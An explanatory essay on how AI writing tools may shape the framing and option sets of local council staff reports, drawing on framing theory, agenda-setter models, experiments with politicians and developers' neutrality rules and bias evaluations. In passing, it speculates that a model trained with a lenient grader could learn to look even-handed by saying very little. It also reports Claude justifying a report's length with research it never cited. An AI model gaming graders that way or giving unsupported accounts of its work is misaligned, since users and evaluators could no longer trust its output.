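# How AI Writing Tools Shape the Framing of Local Policy Reports

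## How a policy report frames a decision, and where AI enters

A staff report is the document that officials give the elected members of a local council before a vote. It sets out the background, the options and usually a recommendation, on matters from a paving contract to a new zoning code. Members with full agendas rely on it heavily. In Park City, Utah, the template for the *City Council Staff Report* directs authors to write an executive summary from which a member "really pressed for time" could still make a good decision.

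Officials, consultants and residents now write such reports with help from large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are AI systems trained on text that write and edit in reply to instructions. They can help with grammar alone or also with the framework of the analysis: what the problem is, which options exist, what criteria to judge them by and what form the conclusion takes. A model's framing default is the framework and emphasis it supplies when a user asks for a report without specifying them. One suspected default is balance-seeking, the tendency to present both sides and end neutrally or with a compromise. In a report to a council, this tendency may determine which proposals look moderate.

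### The parts of a staff report

Cities order the parts of a policy report differently, but the reasoning goes from a problem to a recommendation. At each step, the author makes a choice that the finished report presents as a given.

The problem definition comes first. Park City tells its staff to define the problem, not the solution, in no more than five sentences. Bardach (2012) explains in *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* that a careless definition implies a solution. "There is too little shelter for homeless families" suggests building more shelters, whereas "Too many families are homeless" also allows for helping families keep their housing.

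How a report defines a project's purpose can determine which alternatives it considers. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek and sell some of the water to a neighbouring rural water district. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, whose permit the city needed, took the purpose to be supplying both users from a single source, so it studied only single-source alternatives. Landowners sued, and in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997) the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the Corps. "The broader the purpose, the wider the range of alternatives," the court wrote. The narrow purpose had excluded a whole category of reasonable alternatives, such as connecting Marion to an existing pipeline seven miles from its treatment plant and leaving the district to find its own supply. The judges allowed that a single source might well be best, but faulted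 the Corps for never checking. The duty they enforced comes from federal environmental law, which does not govern an ordinary staff report, so a narrow definition in one can easily go unchallenged.

Someone must decide where a report's history section begins, even though the section looks like a plain record. The City of Shoreline (2025), in Washington State, asks for earlier council direction, what staff have done since and how far residents took part. A zoning history that opens with the council's request for more homes leads readers to see the decision differently from one that opens with a residents' petition. Salt Lake City's manual, under *Items to be addressed before submission to City Council (for most issues)*, lists the relevant criteria and the cause of the problem as background information, though people can dispute both.

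A report also frames a decision through its option set, the list of alternatives it gives decision-makers. Bardach advises analysts to start with every alternative they might want to consider and end with two or three. Most of that cutting happens before any council member sees the text. Park City requires a "null alternative", an account of what happens if the council does nothing. Shoreline makes the alternatives section optional. In California, the City of San Rafael's *How to Write a Staff Report* places the options near the end, as alternatives to the action staff have already recommended.

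The criteria are the standards for judging each option's outcomes, such as cost, fairness and privacy. Bardach argues that values enter an analysis mainly through the choice of criteria, since two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about which outcome is good. The comparison then applies the criteria, often in lists of pros and cons. Here the author controls argument salience, which is how much emphasis each argument gets through inclusion, space, order and commitment (how firmly the text asserts it). Because a list can give a small inconvenience and a ruinous cost one line each, it can also create false balance, which means treating positions as equally supported when the evidence or arguments for them are not equal.

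The recommendation gives the report a stance for, against or neutral on the proposal. Shoreline has staff begin with "Staff recommends that the City Council" and wants the analysis in the alternatives section to support that recommendation. San Rafael tells authors to write "finds" or "concludes" instead of "staff feels", so that a judgement reads like a result. This isn't improper, since councils employ staff to advise them, but it means that human-written staff reports were never a neutral baseline from which AI might depart.

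### Framing: selection and salience

Communication scholars call these choices, taken together, framing. According to Entman (1993), in *Framing*, a writer frames a subject by selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient than the rest, so as to promote one reading of the subject. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable, and a writer can make a point salient by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. Frames typically define a problem, name its causes, pass a moral judgement and suggest remedies. AURA Lab at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville reports that critics think the term has come to cover so much that it explains little. That objection has less force for staff reports, because several of these functions have their own headings, where anyone can find them.

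The options a frame leaves out may matter as much as those it includes. A text can treat the options it presents fairly and still be one-sided because it omits others. Entman's example is American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War, which presented two remedies: war soon, or sanctions with war probably later. The press covered the dispute between them, but negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame and so had little chance of gaining supporters.

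Wording alone can also change people's choices. In an experiment that Entman describes, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked subjects to imagine a disease threatening 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 of them, 72 percent of subjects preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22 percent preferred the same programme when it was described as letting 400 die. This was a single survey question, which is very different from a report that readers can discuss and contest over several meetings. Entman cautions that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence its audience.

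### An invented example: building heights near a station

The council of a hypothetical town must decide how tall buildings near the railway station may be. The current limit is two storeys. Everyone agrees that rents near the station have risen 30 percent in five years, that the vacant lots around it would hold about 60 homes per storey, and that nearly all the houses on the adjoining streets are two storeys high and a century old. Two officials each draft a report.

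| | Report on housing cost | Report on neighbourhood character |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Too few people can afford to live near the station | New buildings could overwhelm the streets near the station |
| Main criterion | Homes added | Fit with the existing houses |
| Lowest option | Keep 2 storeys (120 homes) | Keep 2 storeys (120 homes) |
| Middle option | Allow 6 storeys (360 homes) | Allow 3 storeys (180 homes) |
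| Highest option | Allow 10 storeys (600 homes) | Allow 4 storeys (240 homes) |

Both reports include the status quo, neither contains a false statement, and an author who recommends the middle option in either will look moderate. But the middle option in the housing report permits twice as many homes as the middle option in the character report, and it is two storeys taller than the tallest option in the character report. Four storeys is the boldest option in one report, but the other omits it, so members can vote on it there only if one of them proposes it.

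Bardach describes a procedure that produces such middle options. For a quantity like public housing rent, he suggests setting an upper and a lower limit and choosing a point between them, and he partly endorses taking the midpoint. But he adds that choosing each limit is a small policy problem. A person or AI tool that goes straight to the compromise skips that problem and accepts whatever range was already given.

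### Three kinds of AI help

How much of this an LLM changes depends on the task the user gives it. A user who wants polishing supplies text and asks for better wording. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' messages to ChatGPT, puts such requests in a separate category, the smallest of five, in which the student wants existing content transformed and nothing new added. But a request for rewording can also ask for new content. One student who asked ChatGPT to "reword" a passage also told it to add what a sum of $11,000 had paid for. An official who asks for a "more balanced" version of the station report could likewise get back a different argument.

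When AI fills in a given structure, people decide the framework and the model writes the paragraphs. *Using AI to Strengthen the North Carolina Benchmarking Project* (Huynh, Cole and Pasha, 2025) describes this approach for an annual report that compares municipal services. The team uploaded the two previous reports as models of form, reviewed an outline for each chapter, and only then had the AI draft from transcripts and notes of meetings with the municipalities. For each strategy, they prescribed one sentence on its definition, one on its impact and one giving an example. This format has no place for a strategy's drawbacks, an omission made by the team rather than the model. The team had to guard against invented examples, because the model sometimes produced plausible ones that nobody had mentioned in the meetings.

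AI tools influence framing most when they propose a report's structure. The user gives a topic and perhaps some documents, and the model returns the problem, the options and the conclusion. Zavala (2025), in *ChatGPT Wrote This Title (And Your Competitor’s Staff Report)*, describes a colleague in a California city who got a generic report at the first attempt. Zavala then added material from earlier staff reports and received "a tailored recommendation". The old reports tied the text to local history. Zavala does not mention whether staff had already decided what to recommend, so it is unclear whether the model wrote up their position or supplied one.

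Specialised products can make these distinctions less clear. Route Fifty's *An AI tool built by local government, for local government* (2025) reports that nearly 50 local governments use Madison AI. The software gathers laws, planning documents and past decisions and turns them into a staff report with a background summary within minutes. Its chief executive says that relying on a government's own records protects against unsuitable sources, which is reasonable. But the software still selects which past decisions to include, and an overworked planner may never learn which ones it left out.

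It also matters when AI enters the writing process. In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025), many participants started from a draft that ChatGPT had generated, so they saw a structure before writing their own. ChatGPT wrote 87.1 percent of the 641-word essay that one participant handed in. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) likewise found that AI drafts were central to how participants wrote short stories, though participants did not necessarily keep them word for word. These habits may only partly carry over to city halls, because students and storytellers have no house template and no planning director reviewing their drafts.

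### What Claude added to one municipal report

In one published exchange, a user's choices can be separated from a model's. Pfeiffer (2025), in *Hey AI, Write a Report on Innovation in Local Government*, an article on a Rutgers University site, played a township administrator and asked Anthropic's Claude to act as the assistant. The prompt specified the role, the readers (elected officials and the administrator), plain language, and the topic, with an emphasis on digital technology. It also set the main contents: what innovation means, steps to introduce it, then do's and don'ts. By asking for steps to introduce innovation, Pfeiffer had already decided that the township should have more of it, so the lack of any option to leave things alone comes from the prompt.

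Claude wrote the rest in about 40 seconds. It added a section on practical benefits that Pfeiffer had not requested, with headings for resident services, efficiency and cost savings, but no matching section on costs. Risks appear mainly in the list of don'ts, as mistakes in carrying out the plan. The five recommended steps are an assessment, "quick wins", building support among staff, a phased introduction, and measuring results to demonstrate success and justify further innovation. The first of the do's is to start small, the first of the don'ts is to rush, and the conclusion recommends a "thoughtful, measured approach", though the prompt did not mention pace. A township whose permit system was collapsing might have needed to replace it quickly, but the report does not include that option.

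Pfeiffer then asked why the report was only about 800 words long. Claude replied, among other things, that research in public administration shows decision-makers engage better with concise reports, but it cited no studies. An explanation written on request is poor evidence of why the report was that length, though it can make a default length sound like professional judgement.

Pfeiffer reviewed and formatted the text in less than half an hour and found "no substantial reason to edit the content". Pfeiffer adds that, in practice, an administrator would spend about another hour fitting it to the municipality, with examples of its current practice and any problems with it. These edits could easily leave the gradual plan intact. Still, one answer from one model cannot establish a tendency to recommend gradual change, and many human consultants would also have recommended small steps. The report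 also did not cover rival proposals awaiting a vote, where a preference for gradual change would favour one side more.

### From a model's default to a local debate

A default can steer a town's politics only if several conditions hold, and researchers can test each one separately. For example, even a strong default has no effect in a town where the planning director rewrites the options.

1. The model has a default. Across many requests that prescribe no framework, it returns similar problem definitions, option sets or conclusions.
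2. The default survives into the report. After officials have edited the draft and poured it into the city's template, its framework, stance or argument salience still differs from what they would have written unaided.
3. The report changes what officials or residents think. This is opinion shift, a change in what a person believes after writing with or reading AI text. It needs evidence about people, because a text can change while every mind around it stays put.
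4. Many reports shift the same way. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of texts or opinions across many people, and it can happen even if each single text improves. A hundred towns could each receive a clearer station report and all receive the same three heights.
5. Readers can tell. Disclosure means telling readers that the authors of a document used AI, and possibly how. A bare notice of AI assistance would look the same whether the model had corrected the commas or chosen 3 storeys as the middle.

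## Theory: how much power lies in drafting the options

An LLM's default can influence a town's decision only if whoever drafts the options has power over the vote. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power" (as quoted on the site Quotewise). Political opponents, unlike students in a debating contest, do not agree beforehand on what the question is, and the choice of question favours one of them.

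According to *E. E. Schattschneider*, a scholarly essay on the book, its major contribution was the concept of agenda-setting, the contest over which disputes get onto a crowded agenda. Schattschneider was also interested in how many people a dispute draws in. A report that treats building heights as a matter of shadows and traffic counts keeps the argument among planners and developers, while one that treats them as a matter of rents gives tenants across town a reason to join.

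Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz took the idea further in the early 1960s. At the time, many researchers studied local power by looking at who won when a city made a decision. Bachrach and Baratz objected that people also exercise power earlier, by using a community's values and procedures to limit its decisions to safe issues. They called this nondecision-making. If the council of the station town never receives a report on buying the vacant lots for public housing, the defeat of that idea will not appear in the voting record.

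Nondecisions are hard to study because a researcher has to find evidence of something that did not happen. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of Bachrach and Baratz, adds that the concept mixes up issues that someone covertly suppressed with issues that drop out through a general bias in how a community does things. An option missing from an AI draft would usually be the second kind, since it can be left out without anyone intending it. Such omissions are also easier to study than the cases of the 1960s, because a researcher can send an LLM the same request a hundred times and count the options that never appear. The researcher still needs a list of options that could have appeared, and the two sides of a zoning dispute will supply different lists.

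### The setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed how to calculate the power to propose. In their model an "agenda setter", such as a school superintendent with a budget, makes the only proposal, and voters either accept it or keep the status quo. Each voter has one favourite level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are above or below it. The setter knows these preferences and wants to spend as much as possible, so looks for the highest figure that at least half the voters will accept.

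Suppose the council is voting on a building height instead of a budget. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume also that a councillor minds a storey too many exactly as much as a storey too few. Call the status quo q and the councillor's ideal height x, with x above q. The councillor will vote for a proposal p taller than q as long as p is no further from x than q is. If p is above x, this means p − x ≤ x − q, or p ≤ 2x − q.

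Let m be the ideal of the median councillor, the one in the middle when councillors are ordered by their ideals. If the status quo q is below m, the setter can pass any proposal between q and 2m − q, because everyone at or above the median will accept it and together they are a majority. Any higher proposal fails because the median councillor and everyone below will vote no.

Suppose the station town's current height limit is 2 storeys, and its five councillors' ideal limits are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 storeys. The median ideal is 5, so the highest limit staff can get approved is 2 × 5 − 2 = 8 storeys.

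| Councillor's ideal height | Tallest proposal accepted over 2 storeys | Choice from a menu of 4, 8 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 or 8 (equally far) |
| 8 | 14 | 8 |

The proposal for 8 storeys passes by three votes to two, even though four of the five councillors prefer 5 storeys to 8. The councillor whose ideal is 5 is indifferent between 8 and 2, and Romer and Rosenthal count indifference as a vote in favour. If they counted it as a vote against, staff would have to settle for 7.

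If amendments are open, any member can propose 5 storeys, which beats 8 by four votes to one, and no other height can then beat 5. The whole gap between 5 and 8 comes from the rule that nobody else may propose.

Romer and Rosenthal's setter wants the largest budget, but the setter's power doesn't depend on that motive. Any height above 2 storeys and up to 8 will pass against the status quo, so the outcome depends on which height is proposed, whether an ambitious planning director chooses it or an LLM produces it by default. With the same preferences, the same council would approve the middle option of the housing report, 6 storeys, by three to two, or that of the character report, 3 storeys, by four to one. Depending on whether the default is cautious or expansive, the approved height can end up below or above what the median council member wants.

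The setter's power also depends on what happens if the proposal fails. If the current limit were 4 storeys instead of 2, the most staff could win would fall to 6. In Romer and Rosenthal's example of a bridge, the worse the old one is, the more spending voters will approve for a new one, because the alternative is keeping the old one. They proposed to test the idea on Oregon's school districts, which could levy a certain amount without a vote. That amount grew by 6 percent a year from a base tied to each district's spending in 1916. Where the base was tiny, rejecting the budget could leave almost no money for schools. The setter model therefore predicts that districts with a low base in 1916 will spend more today than otherwise similar districts with a high one. If spending matched what the median voter wanted, the base would make no difference.

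In a council chamber, as in the setter model, the law fixes the fallback, but staff describe it to members. Their report might persuade members that builders cannot make money on two storeys, so keeping the limit would leave the lots empty. If members then judge the status quo as if it were 0 storeys, they will accept anything up to 10. On this reasoning, the section on doing nothing, which Park City calls the null alternative, can change the outcome more than a few adjectives in the recommendation can. Yet it looks like a formality and is an obvious part to delegate to an LLM.

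The setter model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process", as Rosenthal (2012) concedes in *The Setter Model*. The original paper leaves out uncertainty, bargaining and repeated votes, though *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) later covered uncertain turnout and sequences of elections. The original paper also warns that legislators may have far more chances than voters in a referendum to trade votes and generate new alternatives. A council can usually amend a proposal or send it back to staff, so the limit of 8 storeys is best read as an upper bound on staff power. How close staff get to it depends on how hard it is for a member to prepare a rival proposal and defend it at the meeting.

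Repeated votes do not necessarily protect a council from the person who drafts the proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, each tailored to the policy that the last vote left in place. It proves that the setter gets their favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even when voters look ahead. The result requires a rich set of possible policies, such as the ways of dividing a sum of money.

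A simplified case with short-sighted voters shows how this can happen. Three districts have 4 million dollars each, and an official wants the money for a new headquarters. Each district votes for any proposal that immediately increases its own share. The official first offers two districts 5 million each and the third nothing, which leaves 2 million for the headquarters. This passes two to one. The official then offers one of the winners 6 million, the other winner nothing, and the loser 1 million. This also passes, and the headquarters now has 5 million. A third proposal gives the two poorest districts 1 million and 2 million and the richest nothing. It passes the same way, leaving the headquarters with 9 of the original 12 million.

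There is no such opening when building height is the only issue, because once the limit is 8, no majority will vote to raise it. But a real zoning code also covers parking, fees and affordable units, and staff write report after report on it.

### Menus and the compromise effect

Staff reports often list several options, and this can reduce the drafter's power. Suppose the report offers 4, 8 and 12 storeys, with 8 labelled as the balanced middle course, and each councillor votes for the height nearest their own ideal. As the table shows, 4 storeys gets at least three of the five votes. The 8-storey option would have passed if it had been the only alternative to the status quo, but it loses because the report also offers 4. The 12-storey option, included to make 8 look moderate, changes no one's vote.

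People behave this way when they know what they want. In 1989, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson studied people who are unsure and described what became known as the compromise effect, in which a product tends to gain buyers when the set of choices changes so that it falls in the middle. Simonson's explanation is that unsure people look for the option they can best justify. A middle option is easy to justify because it avoids the drawbacks of both extremes.

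Such a reason is useful to a councillor who will have to explain a vote to angry residents. But shoppers choosing among products do not attend public hearings or answer to a party, so the size of the effect in a council is an open question.

It would not have to be large to change the result. In the station town, the councillor whose ideal is 6 storeys is equally far from 4 and 8, and might break the tie in favour of 8 because it is the middle option. Suppose the councillor with an ideal of 5 is actually unsure whether 5 or 7 would be best, and also settles for the middle as the reasonable choice. With the vote of the member who wanted 8, 8 storeys wins three to two, whereas without the two hesitant councillors' shift to the middle, the council would have picked 4 from the same menu.

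Framing power thus has two easily confused sources. The first is a closed menu, which gives the drafter power even over councillors who know exactly what they want, as in the vote between 8 and 2 storeys. The second is the label "middle", which sways only councillors who are unsure. When preferences are firm and any member can move an amendment, the council ends up at 5 storeys however the report describes the choices.

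If an LLM tends to favor compromise, leaving the building height most members would have preferred off the list of options may therefore affect the decision more than using the word "balanced" in the conclusion.

### Experiments with elected officials

Research suggests that elected officials can be unsure enough for wording to sway them. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the same decision tasks, including a version of the Kahneman and Tversky disease problem, to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to samples of citizens. The paper's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, gives the disease problem results for 154 politicians. An estimated 41 percent chose the gamble when the text described the outcomes as lives saved, and 80 percent did when it described them as deaths. Among 1,557 citizens,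 the figures were 36 and 71 percent, so experience in office did not visibly reduce the effect of wording.

The tasks were hypothetical, and the participants were national and regional legislators, not town councillors. But in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen gave a modified disease problem to 440 local politicians across the United States, and the gain and loss frames changed their answers too.

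A task on the status quo is closer to what a staff report does. Sheffer and colleagues offered 377 politicians two economic plans, one with 3 percent growth and a 3 percent deficit, the other with 5 percent growth and a 5 percent deficit. They randomly chose which plan to present as the existing policy. About 67 percent of the politicians chose the plan presented that way. The same 5 percent growth plan won 66 percent support as the status quo but only about 31 percent as the alternative.

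The paper's abstract describes politicians as more attached to the status quo than other people. That is doubtful on these numbers, because 64 percent of citizens also chose the labelled plan and the margins of error overlap. The label had a large effect in both groups.

Politicians' choices differed little by ideology. Those who opposed government intervention in the economy chose the labelled plan 70 percent of the time and the rest 66 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Evidently, a politician can have a general outlook without having a firm preference about a particular proposal.

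The third task bears directly on staff recommendations, although Sheffer and colleagues designed it to study the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to keep paying for something because one has already paid a lot. Participants read that the government had put $500 million into a loan programme for small businesses five years earlier, and that the programme had returned less than officials projected. The department was now asking for another $100 million, which its officials projected would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Of 382 politicians, 84 percent voted for the extension, compared with 71 percent of citizens.

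The size of the shortfall made little difference. Support was 86 percent when $50 million was missing and 81 percent when it was $200 million, the opposite of what one would expect if larger losses made people more willing to keep spending. The supporting materials do not include a version with no loss, so some of the support may come from trust in the department's forecast. The politicians had one paragraph with one proposal and no second opinion, which is close to the setter model's take-it-or-leave-it choice, and most of them supported the proposal. In some versions the vote fell a month before an election, with reporters asking questions, but support was only about five points lower in those versions, a difference that could easily be chance.

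Other research suggests that politicians are hard to persuade once they have taken a position. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret evidence that sometimes went against their prior attitudes. The politicians relied more on those attitudes when given more evidence, although the researchers had expected them to resist unwelcome evidence at first and give way as it accumulated. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two members of the team, Dahlmann and Petersen, still believe that evidence eventually changes political attitudes, as it has on global warming, but they do not expect it to do so quickly.

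These results are compatible. The disease problem and the two economic plans were new to the politicians, who had made no promises about them, while the Danish experiments concerned questions on which the politicians already had attitudes. If that difference explains the results, the framing of a report will have the most effect on items that nobody campaigned on, like a software contract or a change to the parking code, and the least on a station plan that has filled the town hall for three public meetings. Officials would also most readily hand those low-profile items to an LLM, and members are least likely to read them closely.

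One way to measure staff power would be to count how often councils adopt staff recommendations, but such counts are harder to find than claims about how often this happens. In *Smart Support for Councillors*, a research note from New Zealand, Clark (2025) says that overloaded councillors often accept staff recommendations "without robust scrutiny", but gives no rate.

A high adoption rate would be weak evidence that staff influence outcomes. In the setter model, a well-informed setter never loses a vote. If staff in one town push for 8 storeys, and staff in another work out that the median member wants 5 and propose that, both councils adopt every recommendation, but only the first town's staff have changed the outcome.

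Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2016) point out in *Shaping Political Preferences* that information always comes from someone with more or less power, so its effect is hard to separate from the sender's authority. A paragraph written by an LLM carries the staff's authority when it appears in a staff report. It would be more informative to count how often members propose an option that the report left out, and how often that option wins.

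### A second analysis for councillors

Clark argues that AI could reduce staff's control over framing. Full-time staff decide which questions a report addresses and which options it evaluates. Most New Zealand councillors serve part-time, and in a large city they may face 500 to 1,000 pages per meeting cycle, often with two or three days to read them. Most councils can't afford a researcher for every councillor, but an AI assistant that summarises the papers, finds weaknesses and suggests questions would cost very little.

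Romer and Rosenthal (1978) left open whether competition for the agenda setter's position would bring outcomes back to what the median voter wants, and noted that such competition is costly to organise. A cheap AI assistant reduces that cost, which partly answers their question.

Leaving councillors without an AI tool may also worsen the imbalance, because staff already have such tools. The New Zealand Initiative (2025), the business-backed think tank that published Clark's note, says in a newsletter that the councils' AI projects serve administration and customer service. Hutt City Council reports that AI saves its staff 38 minutes a day.

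Clark's main evidence is a demonstration rather than a trial. Clark took a real 68-page report on a transport plan, which went to Wellington City Council in December 2024, and imagined a councillor giving it to an AI assistant. The prompts were for a summary, risks and flaws, questions to put to officers, and an economist's view. The output is impressive at first sight. It lists ten flaws and fifteen questions, many of them sharp, such as what happens if the national transport agency declines to share the cost.

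But the answers contradict each other. The summary describes a ten-year programme with budgets of $150 million, $300 million and $250 million. The list of flaws, drawn from the same document, mentions $300,000 for developing the plan and includes the lack of robust costings for infrastructure. The summary also describes a plan that incorporates feedback from public consultation, whereas the list puts consultation after a draft due in 2026.

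If a councillor had objected to a $700 million programme, staff could easily have rebutted the objection. Clark warns in general terms that AI can invent things and that people must check its output. But Clark also presents the summary as freeing the councillor from gathering information, and checking it against 68 pages would use up much of the time it saved.

Better LLMs may make such errors rare, but they would not fix another weakness. Nearly everything in the output concerns how to complete the plan. It includes requests for milestones, targets, funding and an equity assessment. The assistant came closest to proposing other policies in the economist's section, which mentions road pricing and parking charges. It never set out a rival plan for the council to vote on, partly because it was not prompted to. In the setter model, though, a councillor with fifteen good questions about the 8-storey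 proposal still has to choose between 8 storeys and 2. Knowing that 5 is feasible and having a motion to adopt it would change the vote.

An assistant is more likely to supply the missing option if it differs from the system that staff used. Suppose staff and a councillor each ask a different LLM once, and each LLM omits the 5-storey option from 40 percent of its answers. If the omissions are independent, both answers will lack the option in 16 percent of cases (0.4 × 0.4). If the two LLMs always omit it together, the figure stays at 40 percent and the second answer never supplies the missing option. With an omission rate p and a correlation r between the omissions, the chance that both answers lack the option is p² + r·p(1 − p). A correlation of one half gives 28 percent. The percentages are invented, but they show why similarity between LLMs, which audits can measure, matters for Clark's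 proposal.

A shared document can have the same effect as a shared LLM. In Clark's demonstration, the councillor uploads the staff report, so even an unrelated system starts from the staff's definition of the problem and their options. Clark warns of a similar danger, that AI systems might favour material the council produced, which would defeat the purpose. A councillor could reduce this risk by first giving the assistant only the bare facts, asking for as wide a range of options as possible, and then opening the staff report to see which ones are missing. Even the LLM that staff used may give a different answer to a different request.

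The Danish findings suggest that a second analysis will seldom change the minds of members who have already decided. In the station town, no minds need to change, because four of the five councillors already prefer 5 storeys to 8 and lack only a motion to vote for.

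## Developers' documents: why models tend toward balance

An LLM that settles on the middle option in a report may do so because of its training. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidelines for how their models should handle contested political questions, and both make balance the default. But these guidelines concern opposing viewpoints, which are somewhat different from a council's choice between 4 and 8 storeys.

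### The written rules

Anthropic's rules for Claude are in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), published in January 2026, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* says that people across the political spectrum should rightly see Claude as fair. On political and social topics, Claude should lean toward balanced information, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer political opinions, much like a professional who deals with the public. Claude should try to represent several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks.

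Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can change these defaults within limits. A company selling report-writing software to cities could instruct Claude to end every report with a firm recommendation, and the planner using the software might never see that instruction.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as reorganised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The company dropped most of its guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear.

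The strength of such a default depends on its level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that users can override a user-level principle only by explicit instruction, whereas hints can override a guideline. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule in the 2025 version. If that still holds, an official who uploads ten old reports in favour of taller buildings has not overridden the rule, because the uploads are not an explicit instruction to argue the same way. But the 2026 revision adds guidance on using past chats and other context to work out what people intend, so the uploads might count as evidence of what the official wants.

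Google's public description of its Gemini app also calls for several viewpoints on contested topics unless the user asks for one. A July 2025 version of the standing instructions xAI publishes for its model Grok was much less cautious. It told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

### How the companies score neutrality

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair came from opposite political sides, for example one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican healthcare policies. Some pairs asked for persuasive essays, others for funny stories or an evaluation of the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three measures.

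| Measure | What the grader looked for | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence for both requests | 95% | 94% |
| Opposing perspectives | Answers that acknowledge the other side, for instance with "however" | 46% | 35% |
| Refusals | Requests that the model declined | 5% | 3% |

Anthropic treats even-handedness as the main measure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent on it, Grok 4 scored 96, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reached 99 percent in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site's own small test also found Claude models close to even-handed, but the site could not find the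 number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the 99 percent figure.

Using a Claude model to grade Claude models invites suspicion, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as well. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one kind of disagreement that matters for policy reports. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that merely acknowledged that an issue is complex and people differ, while Claude marked such pairs as lacking even-handedness. If a developer used the more lenient grader in training, the model could learn to appear fair by saying very little.

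OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from October 2025, describes a test of text answers in realistic conversations, excluding web search. The test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded in ways that range from neutral to politically charged. A grading model checks whether each answer presents political opinions as its own, covers one side more fully, amplifies a user's charged language, dismisses the user's view or refuses without good reason. OpenAI found about 30 percent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias.

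The last figure is a share of all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses is higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75 percent of US conversations on its consumer app touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar, 0.01 percent of all responses would be about one political response in 575. That rate is still low, but it depends entirely on which faults OpenAI chose to list.

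Neither test closely resembles drafting a staff report. Anthropic used single short prompts, mostly about current US politics, and acknowledges that bias could be measured in very different ways. A dispute over building heights often divides members of the same party, so even choosing which two sides to compare would be a framing decision.

### The federal government as a buyer

Developers also have a commercial reason to care about neutrality. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the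 user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so critics can fairly question whether its definition of neutrality is itself neutral.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for LLMs. Its guidance relies mostly on documentation, such as usage policies and summaries of how a vendor built and tested a model, and on giving users a way to report bad answers. It does not require a vendor to reach a particular score on a test like Anthropic's.

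City governments don't have to follow the federal order, but they buy many of the same products. FeedBagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed*, a news digest, includes a prediction that changes made for federal buyers will probably reach widely released products. Anthropic has trained models on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024, so the order cannot have started the trend there, though it may have strengthened it. Fortune (2025) reports that the company rewrote Claude's standing instructions to call for neutral terminology and ban unsolicited political opinions.

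The two principles do not require a compromise. If the evidence favours one option, a truth-seeking model would have to report that.

### From a written rule to a habit

A written rule changes a model only when training turns it into a score. Anthropic writes some of its principles as first-person statements, which it calls character traits. One begins, "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible". The company then uses reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, to reward responses that come closer to these traits. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company also uses the constitution to produce synthetic training examples and rank responses.

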